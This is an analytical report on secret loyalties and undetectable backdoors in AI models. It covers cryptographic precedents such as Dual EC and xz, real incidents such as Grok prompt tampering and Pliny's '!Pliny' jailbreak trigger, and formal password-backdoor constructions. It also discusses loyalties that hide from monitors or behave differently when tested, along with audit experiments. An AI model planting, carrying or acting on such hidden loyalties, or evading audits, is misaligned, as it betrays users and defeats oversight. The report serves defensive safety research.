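*AI Integrity* ranks states as the most likely to attempt an attack on a frontier model. It rates insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely, but gives terrorists a poorer chance of success. An employee recruited by a state belongs to two of these categories. Banerjee has written elsewhere that company leadership and state actors worry him most, which puts executives level with states. These are judgements about motive and means and aren't based on a count of past attacks. *AI Integrity* leaves profit-seeking criminals out of its list of main threats because theft and ransomware pay better for less work. Snoogle is such a criminal, but it can charge every customer who wants a loan, whereas corrupting a general-purpose chatbot brings in no comparable fee.

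### Dual EC and the missing number

Any record of secret sabotage includes only the cases that became known. Banerjee makes this point about sabotage by states. One known example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. The closest known precedent for an undetectable backdoor comes from ordinary cryptography.

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Encryption software uses such numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the encrypted traffic.

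The generator works with points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s has more than 70 digits, but nobody knows an efficient way to get back from P and sP to s. Dual EC uses two public points, P and Q, and keeps a secret number s, called its state. At each step it produces an output r and a new state s′:

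r = x(sQ)

s′ = x(sP)

Here x means the first coordinate of the point. The generator drops the top 16 bits of r and releases the rest.

Now suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. For the right one, the equation of the curve gives them the whole point R = sQ, up to a sign that makes no difference. They multiply it by d:

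dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so whoever holds the backdoor key, d, can now compute every later output.

A suitable d exists no matter who chose the points, because on the curves in the standard every nonzero point is a multiple of every other. An auditor can therefore read the whole algorithm, including its constants, without learning whether anyone knows d. An auditor with unlimited computing power could calculate d but would not know whether the designer had it. The same is true of the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues.

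*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the generator's history, partly through papers released under freedom-of-information law. The generator appeared in a draft standard in June 2004. That October John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the US standards institute NIST, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where the generator's constant Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret that opens the back door. He added that Q could have been generated by a more open procedure, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) had "kyboshed this idea" and he wasn't allowed to discuss it in public.

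By early 2005 two researchers at Certicom had discovered the attack, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it that year to ANSI, another American standards body. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points but advised against doing so, and a product needed the NSA's points to get official certification. NIST published the standard in June 2006, despite two papers showing that the output was measurably biased. Releasing far fewer bits at each step would have stopped attacks based on that bias and closed the back door.

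Shumow and Ferguson gave the public warning in August 2007 in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They had replaced Q with a point whose secret number they knew, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a back door. They didn't know how the designers had chosen Q, so they couldn't say whether anyone knew the secret number for it. NIST responded that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and kept the standard.

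In September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The *Times* wrote that the agency had engineered the weakness in the Dual EC random number generator and pushed the standard on international bodies. Within weeks the security company RSA, whose BSAFE software used Dual EC by default, warned developers against using it, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. NIST advised against using the generator in September 2013 and removed it from its recommendations in 2014.

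Nobody has published d. To learn what someone who holds it could do, Bernstein, his colleagues and other researchers put their own points into four software libraries that encrypt web traffic. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they recovered the generator's state in under three seconds from one RSA library and in about an hour from another. Microsoft's library took up to three hours in the harder of two settings. The fourth library, a certified version of OpenSSL, had a bug that stopped Dual EC from working, so probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in that library.

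Mathematicians showed publicly that a back door was possible about a year after publication, but further mathematics could not have shown that the NSA held the key. The evidence for that came six years later from a person with access to the agency's files. Leaks of this kind would be a greater danger than audits to someone who had planted a white-box undetectable backdoor in a model.

### Juniper changes the lock

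In December 2015 the networking company Juniper announced that unknown attackers had added code to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen routers, which businesses used to encrypt traffic between sites. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* describes a conventional back door in the password check for remote administrators and a separate weakness created by changing the value of Q, a constant in the Dual EC random number generator.

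ScreenOS used Dual EC with Juniper's own Q rather than the NSA's. The attackers replaced some constants, including Q. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) found that if the attackers had chosen the new Q in a way that gave them its secret number, they could decrypt customers' traffic just by listening to it. Juniper had meant to avoid Dual EC's known problem by passing its output through a second generator, but a bug let the raw output through. The bug was already there before the attackers changed Q.

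The attackers took over the Dual EC backdoor by replacing its public constant with one whose secret value they knew. The rest of the code then worked for them as it would have for the original designer. The backdoor had looked exclusive because outsiders couldn't work out the designer's secret value, d, but the attackers didn't need it. The signature backdoor has the same weakness, since anyone who can edit the model can replace the verification key with their own. A planter who leaves a backdoor in a widely used model is therefore also preparing it for whoever next gets access to the weights, even if the planter is a developer or state that means to use it only for good.

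### xz Utils and half a second

The back door in xz Utils shows how patient a planter in the software supply chain may be. xz is a free compression program found on most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Tan became a co-maintainer. Versions released in February and March 2024 contained disguised code that, on some Linux systems, altered the behavior of the program that handles remote logins, so that the holder of a particular private key could run commands on the machine. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

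Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door in xz by accident while testing database software. He noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual and used too much processor time. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the altered versions had reached the stable releases of the major Linux distributions.

The design resembles the signature construction, because the hidden code obeyed only commands that carried a valid signature. Someone who sent ordinary logins to an infected machine would have got ordinary replies. But the black-box auditor in the theorem sees only a model's answers, while Freund could also see how long each login took and knew how long it used to take. Once he had a reason to inspect the code, there was no proof that the backdoor would stay hidden. A signature checker would add a much smaller share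 to the running time of a very large model, so this kind of accidental discovery may be less likely there.

### What people have done to AI models

The public cases involving AI models are much cruder. In October 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. The company said that its commercial models were unaffected and that rumours of disruption to 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. In its statement, it did not explain how it had traced the interference to the intern. ByteDance later sued him for eight million yuan, or about 1.1 million US dollars.

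*AI Integrity* would class this as sabotage, an attack that degrades a model or its training. The intern left no hidden behaviour for anyone to trigger, and no principal stood to gain. But the case shows that a junior person at a major AI company could access and disrupt a training run.

Text planted in public data comes closer to a backdoor. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. According to *AI Integrity*, he placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its model R1, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. The claim rests largely on Pliny's own word, because its source is an article he co-wrote.

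Banerjee's earlier essay says the model was instead xAI's Grok 4, which had trained on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were common. Typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards, though Pliny hadn't intended this. Banerjee wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories, but he may have learned of the DeepSeek claim afterwards. If both accounts are right, Pliny left working triggers in two commercial models, once on purpose and once by accident. Either trigger would be a weak backdoor, because Pliny publishes his methods and anyone can use them, and neither would make the model serve Pliny or anyone else.

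States may have tried something similar on a larger scale. A Russian network of about 150 websites called Pravda has published millions of articles in a form suited to AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. In one preliminary study, chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of their answers, and they referred to Pravda sites almost only when answering narrow questions that few reliable sources covered. The researchers thought the chatbots were filling gaps with whatever a web search returned.

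xAI attributed two changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 to insiders. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. In February, users discovered that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had altered the prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May and had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish its system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring, but didn't name the person responsible.

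The February change had much in common with a secret loyalty, because somebody added an undisclosed instruction that favoured the company's owner. But the instruction was a line of readable text. Users got Grok to repeat it, and xAI could remove it by deleting the line. It covered only one topic and gave the model no scope to help Musk in other ways. People noticed the May change within hours because Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

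In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 had a habit of searching for Musk's posts before answering on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. They could see this because the chatbot displayed its reasoning and searches. No line in the prompt told it to consult Musk's opinions. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and was made by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the prompt to stop this. If the searches had been hidden, users would have had to infer the habit by checking whether Grok's answers followed Musk's views more closely than those of other public figures. If xAI's explanation is right, the model had a disposition to favour a particular person that nobody had planted. The February incident did have a planter, by xAI's account, but the model itself was unchanged.

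## Does a secret loyalty fall under the theorems?

Snoogle's backdoor gives a preset kind of answer when someone presents a trigger. A secret loyalty may have neither a preset answer nor a trigger that anyone chose, so whether the theorems apply to it depends on how far it departs from Snoogle's design.

### Two scales and three cases

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* classifies loyalties on two scales, activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of conditions in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, summarizes this scale in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* as running from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to a context that the model assesses continuously. Action breadth runs from one action that the planter specified in advance to whatever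 action the model selects.

Suppose the bank's lending agent approves any application that contains a certain code. This loyalty is narrow in both activation and action, and the agent hardly differs from Snoogle's old classifier. If the code instead makes the agent serve Snoogle for the rest of the task, the activation is still narrow but the action is broad, because the agent decides whether to approve a loan, soften a contract or keep quiet about a fault. An agent could also combine broad activation with a narrow action, by watching in all its work for moments when nobody is checking and always using them to send Snoogle the same customer records. With the broadest loyalty, the agent needs no code. It looks for any opening to help Snoogle and chooses the method each time.

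Researchers have so far built loyalties near the narrow ends of both scales. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained language models of three sizes to favour one politician under narrow conditions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* places the greatest danger at the broad ends, where the model decides when to act, how to act, or both.

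In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher there, describes three cases. In the first, an always-active loyalty, the model uses its full understanding of its situation to pursue a hidden goal all the time. In the second, a password loyalty, the model pursues the hidden goal only after it reads a password. In the third, a password removes the model's safeguards, so that it follows whatever instructions come next, including harmful ones.

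Davidson fears that each of the three could end in a seizure of power, but they require different amounts of work from the planter. A model with an always-active loyalty could tamper with its successors unprompted once AI systems did most of an AI company's research. For a password loyalty, an insider would first have to put the password where running copies of the model would read it, such as the code base or the system prompt, and those copies could then pass it to others. With a password that removes safeguards, the insider would direct the attack, using the obedient model to put a loyalty into a later one. The same password might also stop AI monitors from reporting the attack. Davidson finds this last case much less worrying than the two loyalties but possibly much harder to defend against. He believes none of the three could be catastrophic until AI systems match human experts at AI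 research.

Strictly speaking, a password that removes safeguards creates a backdoor and not a secret loyalty, because the model has no principal and serves whoever enters the password. This kind of backdoor is also hard to place on the action scale, because the user, not the planter or the model, chooses what happens next.

### A malicious model behind a password

The 2022 definition concerns classifiers whose inputs are lists of numbers, which the planter can shift slightly to make a trigger. The planter can't make such small numerical changes to words, so the definition doesn't carry over directly to prompts. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, proposed a version for language models.

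Their planter has an honest language model f and a malicious one f̂, and delivers a combined model f̃ that contains both. The password travels inside the prompt by steganography, the practice of hiding one message in another. As an illustration they suggest a code made of deliberate typos. If D(t) is the hidden message that a decoder reads out of prompt t, the combined model behaves as follows:

f̃(t) ≈ f̂(t) if D(t) is the password

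f̃(t) ≈ f(t) if it is anything else

Kalavasis and colleagues give the examples of a student who alters academic records and a firm that manipulates ticket prices. But the definition puts no limit on f̂, which could be a model loyal to Snoogle or one with no safeguards.

An auditor who reads the weights of such a model would ordinarily see two models and a password check. To prevent this, the planter obfuscates the whole model using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique guarantees only that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

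The honest and backdoored models give different outputs when the password arrives. The proof addresses this problem with a pseudorandom generator G, which turns an n-bit password s into a random-looking string of 2n bits. The model stores only G(s). To check a password, it runs G on the message from the prompt and compares the result with the stored string.

Suppose we replace G(s) with 2n truly random bits. There are 2²ⁿ such strings, and the generator can produce at most 2ⁿ of them, so the chance that any password fits the random string is at most 1 in 2ⁿ. Almost certainly, then, no input can reach the malicious model, and the combined model gives the honest model's output on every input. The obfuscation makes the combined and honest models indistinguishable. No efficient test can tell G(s) from random bits either, so none can tell the backdoored model from the honest one.

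The result is a white-box undetectable backdoor in a language model, which lets the planter switch the model to any behaviour that a second model can have. The theorem assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation, one-way functions and a suitable method of steganography exist, and that honest developers obfuscate their models. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have a reason to do this, because they could then hand out a model's weights while revealing no more than a paid online service does. They compare this to Microsoft selling Office without publishing the source code.

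Bogdanov and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to believe this kind of obfuscation is possible, but they judge the constructions concretely inefficient and far from practical. Choudhary and colleagues also call the obfuscation impractical, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical.

Bogdanov and colleagues also object to the clean reference, because even the honest models in this theorem must contain a neural-network version of an obfuscated circuit. They find such models more contrived than the networks in their own theorem. The same-size condition makes the honest models odder still, since each would need enough padding to match a program that holds two language models. Today, obfuscation alone would make a supplier's model suspicious, so the theorem would protect the planter only if honest suppliers commonly obfuscated their models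 too.

The other white-box proofs don't apply to chatbots. Draguns and colleagues (2024) claim to have built backdoors in language models that a defender with full access to the weights can't trigger without the key. A defender who can't trigger a backdoor may still be able to detect it, and Bogdanov and colleagues list this work among the constructions that, to their knowledge, have no proof of undetectability.

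### Loyalties that wait for a password

The following comparison of Davidson's cases with the formal definition is this report's own analysis, and none of these researchers has published it.

A password loyalty matches the definition well. It has a backdoor key, the model behaves honestly without that key, and a tester has almost no chance of guessing it. If the model is obfuscated, the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers this loyalty directly, with the loyal model as f̂. The same is true of a password that removes safeguards.

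Whether the theorems cover a secret loyalty in an ordinary language model depends on the auditor's access. A black-box auditor would still be unable to detect a loyalty planted with the 2022 signature construction, because the proof applies to models that write text as well as those that answer yes or no. No theorem shows that the signature checker would stay hidden from a white-box auditor, and the idea that a password-triggered loyalty would do so is based on an analogy with the Fourier networks.

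Even the black-box argument applies only if the planter builds a cryptographic check into the model. Davidson instead has in mind a planter who poisons the training data so that the model learns to associate the password with the loyalty. A learned association lacks the protection of a cryptographic check, so a slightly wrong password might also work, and an auditor with the weights might be able to search for text that has the same effect. The attack may still succeed, and Davidson considers password loyalties very hard for audits to catch, but the proofs give no reason to think every efficient test would fail.

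Somebody also has to deliver the password. Snoogle's customers supply the trigger themselves because they want loans. An army or ministry that uses a secretly loyal model has no reason to enter the password, so the planter needs an accomplice, or at least a document that the model will read. The password then appears in a prompt, which the theorems don't cover and the operator may have logged. An investigator who suspected a particular prompt could run the model with and without the suspicious passage and compare the results. If copies of the model passed the password among themselves, as Davidson fears, one delivery might be enough, but there would also be many more written copies of the password to find.

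Kalavasis and colleagues add signatures to their classifier backdoor so that an outsider who sees some triggers still can't make new ones. They leave open the problem of adding this protection to their language-model backdoor, where the same password works in every prompt. How much a thief would gain depends on what the password unlocks. A rival who stole the password to a model loyal to Snoogle could only make it act in Snoogle's interest, but if the password turns off the model's safeguards, the model would follow the thief's instructions as readily as the planter's.

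Two further gaps affect a planter who wants the model to do a long piece of work. The theorem guarantees the switch to the malicious model for a single window of text. The text grows as the work goes on, and the definition doesn't require that the decoder can still read the password in the longer text. If it can't, the loyalty could lapse. The theorem also concerns one model at a time, while many companies run separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Davidson notes that a password meant to remove every safeguard would have to get past those classifiers too.

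### Loyalties that need no password

An always-active loyalty avoids the delivery problem, but the proof of undetectability no longer covers it. Suppose an honest agent picks Snoogle in 50% of evenly matched comparisons between suppliers, and a loyal one picks it in 55%. By the usual statistical formula, a tester who ran about 1,600 comparisons on each model would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the preference were only one percentage point, the tester would need about 39,000 comparisons on each. A computer can easily run that many, and the test is efficient in the cryptographers' sense.

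The definition therefore excludes this kind of loyalty. If a model does its principal measurable favours on tasks that a tester can reproduce, some efficient test has a useful distinguishing advantage, so the loyalty is not undetectable, even to a black-box auditor. The planter can make the favours smaller or rarer, but then the principal gains less from them.

Choudhary and colleagues' definition of a clean classifier leads to the same conclusion. They call a classifier clean if it does its intended task on ordinary inputs and has no planted trigger. Any classifier that matches a clean one's answers on every input is also clean, whatever its weights. By that standard, a loyalty that never changed an answer would not count as a loyalty, and one that works without a trigger has to change the answers to some ordinary inputs.

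In practice the tester may still fail. The calculation requires an honest model for comparison, which a bank may not have. Without one, the tester can swap the names of Snoogle and its rivals to see whether the agent's choice follows the name, but an honest model may also prefer a familiar supplier. The tester also needs the right tasks. Davidson suggests that experiments should leave both attackers and defenders partly ignorant of the situations a model will meet after release, as they would be in reality.

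Davidson's always-active model could also detect the test. It is always looking for opportunities, but it needn't always act. A model with full strategic awareness would hold back if it detected signs of monitoring, so its behaviour would depend on circumstances. In January 2026, Davidson thought that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but that this could change as models got better at hiding secrets. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger reported low detection overall for the loyalties they studied, but those were narrow.

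A loyalty may also be triggered only by rare natural circumstances. The bank's agent might help Snoogle only when the bank was about to replace all its suppliers, and a military model might act on its loyalty only during an attempted coup. Such a loyalty has a trigger but no backdoor key. The planter may keep the circumstances secret, but other people can guess them because they are facts about the world. Nobody could try every possible 256-bit key, but a team of auditors could write a few thousand plausible crises and test the model on all of them.

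Obfuscation wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the proof of Kalavasis and colleagues depends on nobody being able to activate the malicious model without the password. If news of a coup were enough to activate it, the honest and backdoored programs would give different outputs on inputs that any tester could write, and indistinguishability obfuscation gives no guarantee for programs whose outputs differ.

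The model's ability to tell a real crisis from a staged one protects this kind of loyalty from detection. Nobody has shown that fooling the model is as hard as a lattice problem, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. A good simulation will expose a model that acts on weak evidence, while a model that requires strong evidence may fail to act in a real coup. An auditor with access to the weights can also look for the computation the model must keep doing to check whether to act, even when it does nothing.

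The table shows how fully the proofs cover each kind. "Analogy" means that a proof for another kind of model or backdoor suggests, but does not establish, that this kind could stay hidden.

| What the planter puts in | Is there a key? | Against an auditor who can only query | Against an auditor who reads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password loyalty in an obfuscated language model | Yes | Proof | Proof, if honest models are obfuscated too |
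| Password loyalty in an ordinary language model, with a signature check | Yes | Proof, by the 2022 signature argument | Analogy |
| Password loyalty learned from poisoned data | Yes, but without cryptographic protection | Analogy | Analogy |
| Password that removes safeguards | Yes | As for a password loyalty of the same construction | As for a password loyalty of the same construction |
| Always-active loyalty with measurable effects on ordinary tasks | No | Neither; the definition excludes it | Neither; the definition excludes it |
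| Loyalty set off by rare natural circumstances | No | Neither; it depends on the model's judgement | Neither |

### How hard is a broad loyalty to instil?

The loyalties that would help a coup most thus have the least mathematical protection. They may also be harder to make. To learn a fixed trigger, a model needs only one association between a pattern and a response, and a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough for that. A broad loyalty has to guide the model in situations absent from the training data, where it must recognise an opportunity, work out what would help the principal, and judge whether it can act safely. Developers find it difficult to give models reliable goals even when they work openly, and a planter has to do it in secret. If the planter needs more poisoned data, or data about the principal, the developer has a better chance of noticing.

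However, a large language model already has most of the necessary knowledge. Its training data covers every major government and company, and roughly what each wants. The data also includes a great deal of text by and about people with hidden agendas, such as propagandists, undercover advertisers and employees who secretly work for someone else. A user can tell a model in a single prompt to act as the secret agent of a well-known government, and the model can play the part without further training. On this view, the planter only has to add the disposition to serve the principal. An obscure principal would be harder, because a model can't infer the interests of a small local trade union that its training data doesn't mention.

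Some experiments support the optimistic view of the planter's chances. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), trained a model on harmless-looking details of Hitler's life without giving his name. The model inferred his identity and answered as him, in one version only when prompted to use a particular format. In *Phantom Transfer*, the trait that survived filtering of the training data was a fondness for the United Kingdom.

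But a model can imitate a character, or speak warmly of a country, without working towards anyone's goals. Suppose a planter trains a model to give unusually candid advice to users who say they want to help a certain government. That model may not sabotage a rival state's drone software when it is working alone and nobody has mentioned the government. It has the relevant knowledge in both cases, but whether the disposition to help carries over to the second is an open question. Nobody has yet measured how much more data it takes to train a broad loyalty than a fixed trigger, or whether a better choice of data could remove the difference.

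The answer matters most for a data supplier, who has the least control over training. An insider who controls post-training can use as many examples as they like and keep testing until the loyalty carries over. Davidson suspects that AI companies don't reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely deployed model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. If he is right, the easiest course is probably to train or prompt a separate model to be loyal, without disguising the loyalty, and substitute it for the model that passed the audit. A planter who can do that doesn't need an undetectable backdoor, because the auditors examined a different model.

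## How well do audits find loyalties that researchers have planted?

No proof shows that a loyalty learned from training data is undetectable, so only experiments can measure how hard it is to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. Few of these tests have used a loyalty rather than another hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or flattering the user, so much of the evidence about loyalties is indirect.

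### Sleeper agents and probes

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models with backdoors activated by fixed triggers. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. Training that provoked bad behaviour in order to penalise it could teach a model to hide its backdoor better.

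A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues replied that a very simple detector could catch these models. Their detector, a linear probe, takes the values inside the network at one layer, multiplies each by a fixed number and adds the results. A high total raises an alarm. The totals almost perfectly separated prompts on which the sleeper agents would misbehave from harmless prompts.

But the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. An auditor who never finds the trigger gets no alarm, so the probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it before release. Lamerton and Roger also consider it an open question whether probes would work on a model that its planter had trained to resist detection. White-box tools have since had mixed results on more varied models.

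### A loyalty to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is the most direct test so far. It used models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5 family, each loyal to one real politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

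The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations written to trigger it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations in which the user wasn't extreme, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. An AI judge classified the conversations. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, all false alarms, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

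The researchers then tried to find the loyalty as an auditor would, at five levels of prior knowledge. At the third level, the auditor knows the trigger but not the principal, and at the fourth, the reverse.

The auditor used five query techniques at each level. In the first, the auditor asked the model outright whom it served. In two others, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's reply, or of what looked like its private notes, and let the model continue. In the fourth, the model completed plain text outside the chat format, and in the fifth, it wrote the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each level. A reply counted only if it admitted or displayed this particular loyalty.

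Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic researchers. In Petri, an AI agent plays the user in a long conversation, and another model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. They ran Petri 20 times per model at each level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result of any query technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 | Scores close to those of untrained models |
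| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| 3 | Also the trigger | 0 of 30 | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| 4 | The principal, but not the trigger | 5 of 30 (17%) | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| 5 | The principal and the trigger | 10 of 30 (33%) | Loyal-looking behaviour in 40–50% of conversations, but in 70% with one untrained model |

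A technique that exposed the loyalty in 10% of replies would still score 0 of 30 about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ is roughly 0.04. A score of 0 of 30 therefore makes rates much above 10% unlikely but is only weak evidence against lower ones. Pooling the five techniques gives 0 of 150 for each model at each of the first three levels, which lowers the plausible maximum rate to about 2%. That figure is a little too low, because each set of 30 replies came from only ten different prompts.

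A 2% success rate could be enough for an auditor, because a thousand queries would produce about 20 hits. But the hits would be hard to recognise, because models under this sort of questioning often invent hidden objectives that satisfy the questioner. Lamerton and Roger told their AI judge exactly which loyalty to look for, and 35 of the 106 replies it flagged were still false alarms. An auditor who didn't know the principal would have to distinguish true confessions from invented ones without that information.

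The third level is the most discouraging because the auditors knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty and still found nothing. The query techniques mostly try to get the model to confess, and knowing the trigger may not help much with that. Petri could play that kind of user, but it still had to guess which politician the user should want to help. A conversation about the wrong politician produces the same ordinary refusal that a model with no secret loyalty would give.

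Knowing the principal helped somewhat. At the fourth level, asking the 7-billion-parameter model outright worked in 5 of 30 replies, but the other four techniques never worked on it. Across all techniques, the success rate was 3% to 6%, depending on the model's size.

At the fifth level the auditors knew everything, but the results were confusing. Petri's agent played the politician's angry supporter, who was ready to do something drastic. Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts themselves and found loyal-looking behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest trained model, compared with 14 of 20 with the same model before any loyalty training. With so few conversations, the difference could be chance. A weak model may also go along with a determined user, whoever the user supports.

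As a control, they therefore repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with other politicians in the principal's place. The query techniques succeeded in 18% of replies for the real principal and in 4–8% for each of four others. Petri's scores also set the real principal apart on three of four measures. An auditor who already suspects a particular loyalty can thus confirm it. The auditor could in principle work through a list of suspected principals, but the work would grow with the number of principals multiplied by the number of triggers.

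The low detection rates may partly reflect how brittle the loyalty was. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data with a smaller share of poisoned conversations. The loyalty appeared in 56–65% of the conversations written to set it off. When Petri's agent was given full knowledge of the loyalty and improvised similar conversations, the loyalty appeared in none of 20 for two of the models and in 3 of 20 for the third. A loyalty that fails in unfamiliar conversations is hard for an auditor to find, but it is also less useful to the principal.

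### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. They drew 100 conversations at random from each training set and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
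|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a data set small enough for someone to read through, but in a large one false alarms can far outnumber real detections. In each sample, two clean conversations got the top rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If a developer screened a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, that rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The monitor would also correctly flag perhaps 100 conversations if it caught 40% of the poisoned ones, as it roughly did in the first sample. The developer would need a second, more careful review to separate those 100 from the false alarms.

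This poisoned data was also easy to recognise because much of it showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Training data for a loyalty that tilted procurement advice would look much blander. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that a model can pick up traits from training data that looks innocuous to both human and AI reviewers. Lamerton and Roger accept that such data could defeat their monitor altogether. The monitor works against a planter who hasn't tried to disguise the data, but only if somebody has kept that data.

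### Four teams and fifty-six models

Access to data also seems to have mattered in the best-known human audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and gave it to four teams who didn't know the aim. The aim was to do whatever reward models rate highly. Reward models are programs that score answers during training, and their mistakes can teach a model habits that users don't want.

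Three teams, all with access to the weights and the training data, discovered the aim. They combined data searches, unusual prompts and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into features that people can label. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, there is no way to tell from the game which they needed more.

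A game with human teams is slow, and nobody can replay it once the players know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess to it. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another resembles a loyalty, because the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

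The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about what is hidden. It succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write up to 100 varied openings at a time, which the suspect model completed as plain text. Petri's transcripts lowered the success rate from the chat-only 35.5% to 30.9%, partly because agents that had read them explored less on their own.

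The average hides large differences between models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the planted behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained half the models more effectively not to confess. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest combination, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and most did worse.

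White-box tools were less successful here than in the human game. They raised the agent's average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool adjusts a model's internal numerical values to make it more honest. Models adjusted this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. In other cases the tool produced the right clue, but the agent didn't understand what it meant.

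This doesn't contradict Marks and colleagues' result, because none of AuditBench's tools gave the agent the training data, and the agent was a small model with a limited budget. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent infers from it to narrow as agents improve.

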